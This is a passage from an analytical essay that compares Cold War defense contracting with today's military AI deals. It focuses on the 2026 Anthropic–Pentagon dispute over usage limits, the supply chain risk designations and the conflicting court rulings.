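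They also talk about competition with China and the defense of democracy, often together. When Google dropped its weapons pledge, it described a global contest for AI leadership and added, "We believe democracies should lead in A.I. development." In April 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would help the United States and its allies "uphold democratic values around the world". He was speaking with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency and now sits on OpenAI's board. Raj Shah, an investor in defense technology, told Frenkel that there are "bad authoritarians out there who don't believe in borders".

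These beliefs may well be sincere, but they also serve the companies' interests. Frenkel points out that Meta had renamed itself after a virtual world that many consumers did not want, and that the Army was a customer for its headsets. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center told the Bulletin that leading AI companies also present too much regulation as a danger to national security. That argument would help them even if they never sold anything to the Pentagon.

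O'Mara's comment is consistent with the executives' reasons for helping the military at all. She is describing how they go about it, and a company can sign a contract too quickly even if it is right about Ukraine.

The two sides disagree about whether haste is a fault. If a war may come soon, every month of deliberation adds risk. In November 2025, Hegseth made this argument about purchasing when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That is reasonable for a drone that might not work, because the Pentagon can stop buying it. It is a weaker argument for rushing the terms on which the military can use an AI model, since a supplier may find those terms hard to change once the armed forces depend on its product.

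Bosworth, whose company was developing headsets for soldiers, has also used the valley's past to explain his industry's new interest in defense. He told a San Francisco conference in June 2025, before Frenkel wrote about a return to the valley's roots, that Cold War military spending had helped create Silicon Valley and that there was "a long history here that we are kind of hoping to return to".

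## Where the comparison with the Cold War holds and where it fails

Frenkel called the valley's new military work a return to its roots, and Bosworth hoped for one, but neither set out an argument. What follows is a reconstruction, with O'Mara's history supplying the first two steps and other people the conclusion:

1. Defense money built Silicon Valley.
2. The later distance from the military had particular causes, such as budget cuts and better customers, and was never complete.
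3. Today's AI contracts resemble the Cold War ones.
4. So the companies are resuming an old relationship.

The history supports the first two steps fairly well. The resemblance is much harder to establish, partly because the region has a military past and most of the AI companies don't. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company had no earlier military work to return to. Google left Project Maven and later returned to military work, but the relationship it resumed dated only from 2017. At most, then, Silicon Valley as a region is returning to military work, and the contracts may still be of a new kind.

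### Revenue and research

Fairchild depended on military orders in its first years, and Varian did for much longer. Varian could hardly have afforded to offer the Pentagon help in moving to another supplier. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. When the two sides fell out over its terms, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly made such an offer, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

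The Pentagon could still hurt Anthropic through Anthropic's other customers. In February 2026 Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all supply the military and have invested in Anthropic. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts its losses from the dispute in the billions of dollars, far more than the contract was worth.

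Defense start-ups such as Anduril, which makes drones and cruise missiles, are closer to the Cold War pattern. But their valuations depend heavily on what investors expect. Palantir's valuation had risen to about $455 billion by October 2026, a figure that Weinberger said "is not tied to its revenue" (quoted in Wright 2026, *Beware the Rise of the 'Pentagon-Silicon Complex'*).

The sources of research money have changed too. Federal grants supported Stanford's engineers, and federal orders supported the first chipmakers. AI companies have relied on private investors and sold their models to the public and to businesses. The Pentagon was often the first customer for chips, but it began buying AI models late. Anthropic later built special versions of Claude for national security work. The government still supports the field indirectly, since DARPA helps pay for the university departments where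 many AI researchers trained.

### Ownership

Wright says traditional contractors built weapons that the government often helped design and ultimately owned. He points out that the Pentagon never needed Lockheed Martin's permission to send the F-22 on bombing raids in Afghanistan.

That contrast is stronger for fighter jets than for components such as chips. The Air Force owned the chips in its missiles, but Fairchild kept the knowledge of how to make them and sold chips to other customers. The Cold War arrangement O'Mara describes let companies keep what they learned.

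Toh and Mullins say that the military now mostly rents access to commercial AI instead of owning copies of it. Their main example is the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven and that US forces have used for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. The government paid to develop it, as it paid for research in the Cold War, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The government got less for its money than the Air Force did when it bought Fairchild chips, because the Air Force owned the chips.

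### The two uses Anthropic refused

Control over how the military uses a product is the hardest point to compare, and the Pentagon and Anthropic fought openly over it in 2026.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for them, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon knew about these limits when it gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

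In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include that term.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". This objection applies directly to the Pentagon's term, because a promise to obey the law gives little protection where the law has a gap. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

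The Pentagon's main concern was authority. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's worries "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Michael, its technology chief, added that Anthropic might disable or alter its model in the middle of a war. He cited an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon in the dispute, argues more generally that a military can't plan properly if a supplier it relies on keeps control over lawful uses.

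Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal in early March under two laws.

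OpenAI announced its own agreement on the night of the 27th. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley*, Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, including with autonomous weapons. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said the deal allowed "all lawful use" and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise.

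Both descriptions could be accurate. Altman wrote that the Pentagon already "reflects" his principles "in law and policy", so the agreement may largely restate existing rules. If it does, its protections could weaken when those rules change, and the Pentagon writes many of them. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

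### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of them, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic had no way to access, alter or shut down a model once the military was running it.

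Lin also doubted that the Pentagon feared sabotage. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential. Michael also emailed Amodei about the contract the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

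On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation 2-1. It applied a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic's good intentions therefore did not matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered the point about access by reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't rely on old versions forever. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the judges left it to the president and the defense secretary to balance the risks.

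Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean something subversive and deceptive, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

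The two rulings differ partly because they apply different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the rulings conflict over motive. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin found that it had retaliated against the company's public criticism. The majority's account explains well why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

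Another of the Pentagon's arguments, that AI is unpredictable, is too broad because it would also apply to OpenAI's models. Two of the judges stressed this unpredictability at the hearing in May, and Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

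On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court probably would, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

### What a Cold War contractor could have refused

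A Cold War company could decline to bid for military work, as Steve Jobs apparently wanted NeXT to do, although the Defense Production Act has let the government make companies put its orders first since 1950. After delivery, a supplier had little left to refuse. Lockheed did not choose the targets for Polaris, and a Fairchild transistor worked the same way whoever launched the missile. When one side restricted the other, it was often the Pentagon stopping a contractor from selling sensitive technology to civilians.

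Much of the difference comes from the product. Varian knew what atomic bomb fuses were for, and a company that objected to that use had to turn down the order. The military can use the same AI model to summarize a report or to help choose a target, so a supplier can object to one use and keep the customer. The supplier also keeps making new versions of the model, and its training choices affect what each version will do.

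The "all lawful uses" term would therefore give the Pentagon roughly the control it already had over its missiles. The Cold War comparison supports this demand, because it was traditional and Anthropic's limits were new. It gives much less support to Hegseth's punishment of Anthropic. A supplier that rejects a customer's terms can expect to lose the contract, but Reuters describes the punishment as unprecedented.

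Anduril's contracts are similar enough to those of the Cold War to call its work a return to an old kind of business. I would not use "return" for companies that sell general-purpose AI models, because they rely less on military orders, developed their products mainly with private money and can try to set conditions on how those products are used.

### Opposite lessons from the same history

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley's engineers owe a debt to the country that made their industry possible and should help to defend it. In this view, the industry lapsed during the decades it spent on consumer products and is obliged to resume military work.

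Weinberger and the historian Susannah Glickman read the same history as a warning about depending on private suppliers. Weinberger calls the new arrangement a "Pentagon-Silicon Complex", after the military-industrial complex that Eisenhower warned about in 1961. She is especially worried by executives who control how the military uses their products and have strong views on "whom we should be waging war against".

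Toh and Mullins trace the problem to outsourcing that had begun by the end of the 1970s. During the Second World War, government planners dictated terms to industry, down to prices and wages. Later governments left more of the development of technology to private companies and lost much of their own ability to build and maintain it. Toh and Mullins want the federal government to rebuild some of that expertise, starting with the data systems that military AI relies on, while still buying commercial products.

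This seems to conflict with O'Mara's account, in which the federal government did well by paying for technology and letting others run the work. Both may be right, because an arrangement that is good at creating new industries can still leave the military with too little control over what it buys.

The critics and the Pentagon partly agree. Michael said that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company", which is close to Weinberger's complaint. But Michael's solution was to sign up more companies. That helps if one supplier refuses to allow a particular use, but it does little to reduce the military's dependence on private suppliers as a group.

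More research into the valley's origins wouldn't settle the argument between Karp and these critics. Whether the work is right depends on how reliable Claude would be in an autonomous weapon, how strong China's armed forces are, and what gaps surveillance law has. All three would be the same if Silicon Valley had grown by making household radios, without any defense money.

Karp's argument also needs the premise that people who benefit from public money owe some kind of military service in return. It is reasonable to think they owe something. But in O'Mara's account the start-ups' most important early customer was NASA, a civilian agency, and a company could also meet its obligation by paying taxes or by refusing to help spy on the public. Military origins don't count against later work either, just as a microchip in a hearing aid is no worse because earlier chips guided missiles.

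Executives who think their industry grew up without the government are wrong about its history, and so are employees who think military work is foreign to the valley. That history also shows how both suppliers, such as Varian, and buyers, such as the Navy, become dependent. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. In late October, Toh and Mullins still doubted that the Pentagon had managed to do without Claude.
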